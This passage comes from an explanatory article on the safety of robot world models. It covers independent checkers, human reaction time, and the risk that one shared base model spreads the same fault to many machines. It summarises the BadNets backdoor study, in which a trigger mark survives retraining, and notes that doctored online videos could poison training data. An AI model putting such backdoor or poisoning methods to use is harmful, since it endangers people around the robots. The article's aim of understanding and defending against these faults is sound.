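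A watchdog can't catch a wrong command that arrives on time, so something else has to check the model's commands. Waymo's system produces signals for validating the paths it plans, but they come from the same large model that generates the paths. A checker with its own sensors, like the lidar-triggered brake described earlier, is more likely to catch a mistake that the main model can't detect. For a robot arm, simple limits on speed and force would prevent many injuries without any understanding of the scene.

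Human supervision helps too, but people take time to react. If a safety driver takes one second to notice a mistake and grab the wheel, a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels 14 metres in that time. Households won't have a trained supervisor. Cameron regards safe entry into homes as an important test for world models, 羅 reported. Passing it will depend at least as much on the brakes, limits and fallbacks around the model as on the model itself.

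Nvidia is more explicit about its own models, warning developers not to treat Cosmos 3's outputs as "safety-certified decision making". It calls for external constraints and a safety analysis of the whole system before anyone uses the model to control a robot.

### One fault in many machines

Machines that share a base model can share its faults, even if they have little else in common. Suppose Odyssey-3 often fails to represent glass doors. A drone or a humanoid could collide with one, and a robot arm could knock over a glass cabinet. Their developers might not realise at first that the accidents had the same cause.

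If three companies built their base models independently, and each model had a 5% chance of missing a particular hazard, all three would miss it only once in 8,000 cases. If the companies shared a base model, all three could miss it as often as once in 20. Competing models wouldn't be fully independent, because they learn from similar internet video, but they would still be less likely to fail together than models built on the same base.

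Such faults can survive further training. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network for American road signs to make mistakes when a sign carried a particular mark. They then retrained it on Swedish signs. The mark still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average, although they had not planted the fault in the new data.

Faults can also carry over without anyone intending harm. In *When Does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) found that biases in a pretrained image model can persist after developers adapt it to a new task, even if they have removed the bias from the new data. So a company that uses Odyssey-3 may not be able to fix a problem just by collecting good recordings of its own robot, especially if the base model is frozen.

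Both studies used image classifiers, and neither shows that Odyssey-3 has such a fault. The *BadNets* attack is still relevant because Odyssey's training data comes partly from the internet, where people can upload doctored videos. The effect on a robot would also depend on the decoder. For example, a policy for an arm that never encounters a glass door will work well even if the base model can't represent one.

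A shared model also has an advantage here, because if one customer discovers the problem with glass doors, Odyssey can fix the base model for everybody. Independent developers might each have to learn about it from their own accidents. However, the fix could cause new faults, and with the model in the cloud, every robot could receive them on the same day. Odyssey could limit the damage by giving a new version to a few machines of each kind first and keeping the old one available.
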